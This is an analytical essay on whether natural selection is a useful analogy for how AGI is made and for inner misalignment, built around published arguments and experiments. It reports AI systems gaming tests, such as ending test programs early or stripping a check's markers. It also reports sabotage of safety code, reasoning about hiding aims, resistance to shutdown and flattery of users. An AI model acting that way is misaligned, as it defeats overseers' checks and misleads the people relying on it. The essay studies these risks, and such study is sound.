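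Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

The conditions don't require genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all of them. AI agents can differ in their goals, knowledge and ability to plan. Developers adapt old models into new ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures and data that worked before. Companies adopt or imitate some models more than others. Hendrycks sees the same process in web browsers. Users gave up Internet Explorer as it fell behind, Chrome spread, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome.

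Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments into handing more and more decisions to such systems. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he thinks less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

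This definition covers behaviour that people wouldn't normally call selfish. For example, parents help spread their own genes by caring for their children. One reader pointed out that people are more likely to keep and copy an AI that seems to care about them, so caring behaviour could be "selfish" in Hendrycks's sense.

Lewontin's conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread. Suppose 20% of the AI agents in some market cut legal corners. If companies make 1.1 times as many copies of each of these agents as of each other agent, their share rises to 39% after ten rounds of copying. If audits and lawsuits reduce that ratio to 0.9, their share falls to 8%, yet all three conditions are met in both cases.

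### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think this proves little because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but relies on a narrower one, blind selection, when he predicts that AI will be selfish.

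Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, AI systems are domesticated too. In Boudry and Friederich's example, GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that compete in the wild. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that even when AIs design their successors, people will at first decide which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow. But domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for being lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

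Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that competition largely dictates what people select, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, under strict regulation, and can lose a lot of money when safety fails. The security lapses behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it can go wrong in many more ways and engineers don't understand its workings as well. But breeders could choose which animals to breed without understanding genes.

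The comparison with aviation works only if people can see the failures. A plane crash is obvious, but an agent that breaks the law without getting caught looks like a good product. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which otherwise sides with Boudry and Friederich, also expects selection to produce AIs that flatter their users. It argues that this flattery could reinforce unrealistic beliefs, but that nothing in selection would make an AI want to dominate people.

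Selection can also produce traits that nobody selected for, so people who set the selection criterion don't fully control the result. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for profit. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a mutated version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Some traits changed together because they shared an underlying cause. In Lande's equation for the response to selection, if selection favours one trait with a slope of 1 and doesn't act directly on another, but the two have a covariance of 0.1, the second trait still rises by 0.1 per generation.

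### When selfish AI would evolve

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish, power-hungry AI would evolve under some conditions. In addition to Lewontin's three, these are:

1. Reproductive autonomy: AIs copy themselves without human supervision.
2. Blind selection: no intelligent agent, human or artificial, steers which AIs survive and reproduce.
3. Sustained competition: the AIs compete with one another for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations.

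Boudry and Friederich say that an AI has "gone feral" if it meets the first condition, like a farm animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. Ferality alone isn't enough for natural selection. Most computer viruses, for example, already copy themselves, but they don't evolve because their copies don't vary. Boudry and Friederich suggest that all the conditions might be met through a contest set up on purpose, through human error that releases AIs into a feral state, or through some route that nobody has thought of. As an example of such a contest, they cite an imagined military project in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory, which then builds more of the winners.

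They also doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own development to blind selection, since they could plan it instead. This is less reassuring if there are many such AIs. Each might plan carefully and still have no control over which of them spread, just as companies with careful plans can go bankrupt.

Another worry is that an AI might understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish. Natural selection could produce that selfishness only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They admit that their argument rules out only natural selection as the explanation, and that deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe.

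Boudry still takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than the usual alternative, that an intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature, while the alternative rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

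### When AIs inherit what others learned

Developers can pass what one AI learned on to the next. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare Lamarckian evolution with Darwinian evolution and with a third kind, in which agents also search for improvements to themselves.

In each generation of the model, one of two actions is right, and individuals that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. Action a is right with probability p, and every member of a lineage chooses it with the same inherited probability f. If the right action yields m offspring, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

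log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action was wrong. Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is adapted by its growth regret, the difference between the best possible growth and its own:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their main example, the environment changes so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best value of f, and the rest are still at 0.4. The unadapted individuals have a regret of about 0.081, so their lineage grows about 8% more slowly per generation than the adapted one.

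Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the adapted one gradually takes over. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap to the best value in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates one or more variants of itself, with the agent choosing how many. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

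The table gives the average number of generations each population needs to reduce its regret to a given share of the starting level.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In the Darwinian population, most of the time passes while a rare lineage becomes common. If that lineage started out ten times rarer, this would take about 28 generations longer. If it didn't exist, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation. With inherited learning, a population can adapt even if no individual starts with the right behaviour.

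In this example, inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1% per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to bring its regret down to 1%, which is longer than the Darwinian population takes. Agent-directed evolution always beats Lamarckian evolution, but only because Lo and Zhao define it as the same process with a helpful search added. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for real AI systems.

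Their result about faulty evaluators is more informative. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the best value is 0.6. The agent approaches 0.55 as quickly as it would have approached 0.6, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite their own software. One agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the check relied on.

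Natural selection can still correct the error in the model, but very slowly, because the lineage at 0.6 now has a reproductive advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. For real AI systems, leaving more offspring would mean that people or other AIs copied them more, which needn't make them better for people. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits people reduces an AI's immediate reproduction, and selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour.

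The model partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because natural selection has less effect on the lineages as they learn and become more alike. However, controlling the criterion helps only if it is the right one.

### Training as selective breeding

In Boudry and Friederich's breeding analogy, the breeders choose among finished systems. In January 2026, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposed that training a single model is also more like selective breeding than natural selection.

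A breeder chooses the conditions animals live in and the traits that decide which of them reproduce. Developers similarly choose the text a model learns from, the tasks it practises and the behaviour they reward. In natural selection, nobody makes these choices. Learning within a lifetime is also a poor match for training in this respect, because people can't choose what their brains find rewarding. The critic considers dogs a fairly encouraging case. They have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

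According to the critic, the comparison fails because improvements arise differently. Unlike gradient descent, breeding requires waiting for useful variation to appear. A dog's genome also contains no concept of what people want from a companion, but a language model can describe this in detail. In both respects, the critic thinks gradient descent is more like learning in the brain.

Breeding is also a better analogy for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Dog breeders started with wolves, which already had working brains. Fine-tuning similarly starts with a model that can already write, whereas pretraining starts with random weights.

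This comparison is compatible with the creation claim. Breeders decide how an animal should behave, but they don't work out how its brain will produce that behaviour. Developers can likewise choose the training environment and criterion while gradient descent does most of the design.

### Selection among engineered designs

Selection among finished AI systems gives much less support to the claim that evolution is a useful analogy for how AGI will be created, because competition can determine which designs survive without producing any of them. The commenter who wanted Byrnes to add competing code libraries to his table was right that they compete, but engineers write the libraries, just as people wrote the browsers that competed with Internet Explorer.

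Market selection also supplies very little information. If the market picked the best of ten rival models every year, its choices would add at most about 3.3 bits a year, or 33 bits in a decade, which is far too little to specify a learning algorithm. Engineers also learn from what sells, but they use their own understanding to decide what to build next.

Evolution would be a good analogy for the creation of AIs that had escaped human control and evolved blindly for many generations. But to survive that long without human help, their ancestors would probably have to be very capable already, and blind selection would not explain where those ancestors came from.

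## Does the case for inner misalignment depend on how AGI is made?

If engineers design AGI's learning algorithm themselves, as Byrnes expects, evolution is a poor model of how AGI will be made. But the usual example of inner misalignment, people's use of contraception, also comes from evolution. Shah thought the analogy could fail for how AGI is made and still hold for inner misalignment. Whether he was right depends on what the argument for inner misalignment assumes.

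### The argument without evolution

The argument has three premises:

1. A process shapes a system according to how well its behaviour scores on some criterion.
2. The resulting system pursues goals.
3. Those goals only had to produce high-scoring behaviour during training. They did not have to match the criterion.

The system may therefore pursue something other than the criterion when it meets situations where the two differ. This won't necessarily happen, and the difference may be small if it does.

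Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the criterion and the goal in two equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights, π is a policy (a way of choosing actions), O_base is the training criterion, O_mesa is the goal inside the network, and E is an average. In the lower equation, the network picks the policy that best serves its own goal. In the upper one, training picks the weights, and the goal affects that choice only through the policy. Two networks with different goals therefore get the same score if they behave identically in training.

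One of their examples is an agent that learns to reach the door in a maze. Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both score 1,000. If ten of the mazes instead have a blue door and some other red object, the agent that seeks red things scores only 990. Training now favours the agent that seeks doors, but only by 1%.

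More varied training doesn't always help. In another example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward is for the light. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues call a goal that only correlates with the criterion a proxy. They imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again, it will. Another robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It also cleans well, but if it discovers the soil in a potted plant, it will vacuum that up too.

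Training might produce proxies for several reasons, which carry over to AI to different degrees. One is that pursuing a proxy takes less thought than pursuing the training criterion directly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing it. This reason applies to any system with limited time to think. Proxies may also come first, because a system has to know how its actions affect a proxy before it can use knowledge of how the proxy affects the criterion. This second reason applies to any process that builds a system in small steps.

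Another reason to expect inner misalignment applies much more to evolution than to training a language model. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they couldn't learn about DNA from what they saw or felt. For them to care about genetic fitness, their genome would have had to encode a model of it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it can learn those concepts, though learning them doesn't give it the same goals.

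The premise about goals is the least secure. Hubinger and colleagues assume a system that searches for good plans will have a coherent goal, but they say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. If an AGI turned out to be a large collection of habits, it could still behave badly in unfamiliar situations, but the argument would no longer give a reason to expect it to consistently pursue the wrong goal.

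### Which of Byrnes's conditions it requires

The premise about scoring requires only a process that shapes something and a criterion that guides the process, which is less than Byrnes's outer-plus-inner condition requires. Learning within a lifetime would satisfy the premise, because the brain's reward system supplies the criterion and the learning shapes what a person comes to want.

The argument for inner misalignment doesn't depend on the lead-designer condition either, since a system can learn its goals through an algorithm that engineers wrote. The argument would fail only if engineers could write the goals in directly.

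Hubinger and colleagues consider a design in which programmers write the planning algorithm and separately train a model to predict reward, which the planner then uses as its goal. Training scores that model on the accuracy of its predictions, so a false belief about reward no longer gets a good score just because it happens to lead to good behaviour. This removes some of the ways a system can end up pursuing a proxy goal, but the model's predictions can still be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes expects AGI to have roughly this structure, so the remaining part of the argument for inner misalignment applies to his own forecast.

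The inner-as-AGI condition affects only how long a mistake lasts. If the outer algorithm keeps running while the AGI is in use, further reward might correct a bad goal. But the correction comes after the system has acted, and only if the reward function registers that something went wrong. A system that plans ahead might also avoid the correction, as people do when they refuse heroin because they expect it to change what they want.

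The misalignment claim can therefore be true even if the creation claim is false. What changes is where the mismatch is likely to arise.

### Where Byrnes puts the problem

In the comments on *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes two possible mismatches in people. One is between evolution and the whole brain. The other is between the brainstem, which he treats as roughly the source of reward, and what the neocortex learns to want. He worries about the second because it would also exist in an AGI with a human-written learning algorithm and reward function. He considers it "just different" from the first problem, not easier.

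In *My AGI threat model* (2021), Steven Byrnes defines the inner alignment problem as whether the AGI's learned estimate of future reward is accurate, and the outer alignment problem as whether the reward function reflects what its designers intend. He later described the same distinction in terms of the brain in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. Outer alignment there means that the AGI has innate drives that respond to how well it is following its designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the AGI's sense of how good or bad an imagined plan is accurately reflects those drives.

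The sceptic who asked whether evolution predicts anything apart from doom objected to a popular example, in which evolution selected people for fitness and got people who like ice cream. He pointed out that people like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding, so the link between reward and values looks fairly direct. Byrnes answered with a story that doesn't involve evolution.

An engineer called Ev lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans from scratch who will leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. Injury feels bad, so they will avoid it. Sweet food tastes good, especially when they are hungry. She tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it until it works, and leaves the humans alone for 100,000 years.

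Ev would be surprised by how people behaved when she returned. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. The taste for sweetness, which helped people choose food on the savannah, now leads them to drink Coca-Cola. Some satisfy their urge to explore by staying indoors and playing video games. In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for the AGI's programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for its training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period when AGIs act on their own and invent new technology.

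The story combines inner and outer misalignment. People who drink Coca-Cola are doing what Ev's reward function encourages, so the mistake is in the reward function. People who take Ozempic have learned to want something that conflicts with one of her drives, which is closer to inner misalignment. If we instead treat evolution as the trainer and fitness as the criterion, both cases count as inner misalignment, because evolution produced the drives. So when engineers write the reward function, some of what looked like inner misalignment in evolution becomes outer misalignment. Engineers have more control over that part because they can read and revise the reward function, but Ev could do this too.

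Byrnes uses the story of Ev to show that careful, intelligent design of a reward function doesn't by itself make the results predictable. The story isn't independent evidence that engineers will fail, because Ev is imaginary, doesn't try to study what the drives she designs will lead to in other surroundings, and never comes back to fix anything.

### Pope's use of the same comparison

Pope also prefers lifetime learning to evolution as a comparison, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In 2022, he argued that evolution shaped only people's learning process and reward circuitry, so if we knew those and a person's experiences, we would learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution. Researchers can also observe billions of people today, whereas the human species evolved only once, under conditions that nobody fully understands. In judging how an AI's goals will relate to its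 training, he gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight and human evolution roughly 4%. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Pope accepts that people aren't perfectly aligned with their reward systems. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them maximum reward but killed a family member. He counts this as inner misalignment, because they keep pursuing values they learned earlier instead of reward. But he finds this reassuring. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without them, and Pope doesn't think great power would change that.

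Byrnes and Pope agree on most of the facts here but ask different questions. Pope asks whether people's values resemble what they found rewarding, which they usually do. Byrnes asks whether the designer of the reward system could have predicted those values, and the answer is often no. For AI safety, Pope's question matters more if a rough resemblance is good enough, and Byrnes's matters more if small surprises in an AGI's values could be disastrous.

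The characters in *The Standard Analogy* reach the same disagreement. The pessimist supposes that people could survive only if 100 bits of an AI's goals were right. A random choice of goals would succeed about once in 10³⁰ tries, and gaining a few bits by making the AI more human-like would hardly help. The optimist doubts that the goals must be so exact. She asks how much it would matter if scholars reconstructed a plausible version of a lost Shakespeare play but got some of it wrong. The examples of evolution and human learning don't settle how much error is tolerable.

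### Did evolution miss its target?

Some critics question whether humans are an example of misalignment. In 2023, the writer Kaj Sotala argued that fitness isn't a target but a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured traits change with the circumstances. For example, selection favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that save energy by making neither in others. Developers training a network to classify pictures don't keep reversing the criterion like this. Sotala concluded that, if evolution is any guide, AI should be more likely than animals to do what it was selected to do.

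The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that when a farmer breeds cows for milk, we would normally say he selects for milk, even though he is also, in a sense, selecting for fitness, since the cows that give the most milk leave the most calves. By the same standard, evolution selected people for finding mates and food, making allies and avoiding disease, and most people still want those things.

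One commenter defended the analogy against Sotala by comparing evolution to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Early in training, a tactic may work because the opponents are weak. Later, when it stops working, training discourages it, but the criterion is still winning. Similarly, selection may favour light moths in one place and dark moths in another, always because those moths survive and reproduce better. Sotala replied that AlphaGo only ever had one objective, whereas evolution gave people many drives, some only distantly connected with having children.

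The commenter's other argument is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what we call evolution's target. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, prescribe an action, but others, such as curiosity, compassion and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For almost all of history, nobody could have wiped out a disease, but then people eradicated smallpox, using vaccines and international organisations that had no precedent on the savannah. The drives behind this were old, though an observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a new one. An AI's behaviour could change just as sharply when its options change, even if its goals stay the same.

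Sotala accepts that a drive can outlive the purpose it once served, but he rejects the stronger claim that evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. The commenter thinks the argument needs only the weaker claim. The weaker claim is enough to show that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is the normal result. Smallpox eradication shows how much behaviour can change, but it was also good for human survival, so it doesn't show that such a change will be harmful.

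*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, goes further and suggests that people are fairly well aligned with evolution's supposed aim. Most want there to be future people like themselves, and the human population has grown enormously. A species that thought only about reproduction might never have built the industrial civilisation that allowed this growth. The essay also says that the relevant gene is an inherited trait, not a molecule. If evolution favoured copying DNA for its own sake, cells would carry many spare copies, since these would be very little burden.

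A commenter replied that we can count babies, and that people have far more than they would by chance but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation, but he would probably call an AI with a similar relation to its training criterion misaligned. This seems right, since the argument requires only one case in which the goal and the criterion differ. The essay is more persuasive as a reply to people who treat humanity as a complete failure of alignment.

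Pope raised a different objection in 2023. Each modern person has learned from birth in the modern environment, so Pope sees them as the product of a new training run on different data. On this view, their behaviour is little evidence of how one trained system acts in a new setting, though people often describe modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then deployed in another, where its behaviour went wrong. Similarly, if a developer trained one model on legal documents and another on love poems, a sonnet from the second would not show that the first had failed to generalise.

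This describes people who grow up with ice cream well, but it fits less well when adults encounter something new. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and within a few years many women who had grown up without it began to use it. They already wanted to choose when to have children, and the pill gave them a new way to do so.

The distinction is also less reassuring if AGI learns the way Byrnes expects, because every new situation an AGI meets would then be further training, and its own inventions would help create those situations. Counting this as a new training run is no reason to think it safe unless someone supervises it as carefully as the original training.

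### What gradient descent can do that evolution could not

Pope's 2022 argument also gives a reason why evolution failed to make people value genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could have valued it. Selection works on differences within a population, and ancestral humans didn't differ in this trait. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution could only select genomes, which have to produce workable brains in many surroundings. The equivalent in AI would be trying to set a model's goals by choosing only its architecture and settings, which nobody proposes to do.

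In a discussion of Pope's argument, one reader suggested that if it is too hard to make an animal value fitness, selection can still make it value food, sex and friendship, which are easier to learn and were good enough at the time. But evolution had millions of attempts at finding such goals, and one failure was unlikely to end everything. The reader found this less encouraging for AGI, because its developers may not have as many chances.

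Developers have finer control than evolution did. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares evolution to training with a very sparse reward that many strange sets of drives could have earned. Developers can give a language model billions of examples of the outputs they want, which she thinks leaves far less room for surprises. The pessimist objects that a system may look good in training only because it has learned to look good.

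Yudkowsky and Soares concede many of these differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. Current AIs learn from human text and artificial tasks instead of from living as hunter-gatherers, and gradient descent isn't limited by anything as narrow as the genome. They think language models from 2024 may have relied on a vast number of relatively shallow patterns, although they found this harder to say about models from 2025. They advise readers to use biological analogies with care.

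They use the differences between evolution and gradient descent to argue against the hope that AI will come to care about friendliness and honesty as humans did. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, and the simplest way for a small genome to achieve this was to make people who really were friendly. A genome also couldn't hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so it sometimes produced people who cared about honesty for its own sake. A model trained by gradient descent has room for an enormous number of patterns of conversation, so it doesn't need that shortcut. It can learn to predict what friends say without being anyone's friend, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. Human friendliness is unusual even among animals. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

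They think the analogy still holds in one respect, in that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust a system's inner parts to produce some required behaviour. Many different inner workings can produce the same behaviour, so nobody should expect to get the particular ones they hoped for. This is the argument's third premise, and it doesn't depend on the size of the genome.

Their reply works against anyone who expects AI to become kind because humans did, but it is weaker as a case for pessimism. If gradient descent can give an AI a guide to deception, it can also give it an accurate and detailed picture of what developers want, whereas evolution could never give people such a picture of fitness. The conceded differences remove the reason evolution produced decent creatures, but they also remove one of the reasons it missed its target. Experiments on gradient descent can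 help to show which effect is larger.

### Experiments on unintended goals

A simple experiment published in 2022 closely matches the example of the red doors. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they pursued the wrong thing. It is easy to see why this happened without comparing training to evolution.

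Language models can generalise in less obvious ways. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o never did so. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples didn't show the change, so the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

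In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending a test program early so that it reported success. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed such cheating. The reward depended on passing the tests, so the model learned to cheat.

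As it did, the model's scores got worse on every test of misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, including a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on more complex tasks.

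The researchers could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misaligned behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The tasks and the reward stayed the same, and the new instructions changed only what cheating appeared to mean.

The cheating is a case of outer misalignment, because the reward favoured something the developers didn't want. The sabotage is closer to what the misalignment claim predicts, since it appeared without being rewarded. But it doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal of its own. A likely explanation is that the model had read a great deal of human writing in which people who cheat also deceive and betray, and that learning to cheat led it to adopt the other traits too. The researchers also supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so their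 figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

Evolution would have been a poor guide to these results. It suggests that unrewarded traits can come along with rewarded ones, but it gives no reason to expect one sentence of permission to separate them, since explaining why an animal survived doesn't change what it inherits.

Arguments for the misalignment claim can start from deep learning instead of evolution. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively for higher reward and form internal goals that extend beyond the situations covered by fine-tuning. Ngo also defended the evolution analogy against Byrnes, which suggests that even the analogy's supporters don't need it to argue for misalignment.

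*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares continuing to use the analogy to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all wars when detailed reports from that war are available. One commenter replied that evolution was never the whole argument, only one piece of evidence for the general point that low training error doesn't reveal how a system achieves it. That defence is fair, but the CoinRun experiment now supports the same point with a neural network, and researchers can repeat it with one condition changed.

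For systems built like today's, this evidence makes the evolution analogy unnecessary. It is less decisive for the AGI that Byrnes expects, because applying results from language models to a brain-like learner is itself an analogy. The closest evidence for that design comes from how people come to want things and from experiments on reinforcement learning agents. None of these experiments follows a system that keeps learning for years in a world changed by its own inventions, and many of the surprises from Ev's design arose that way.
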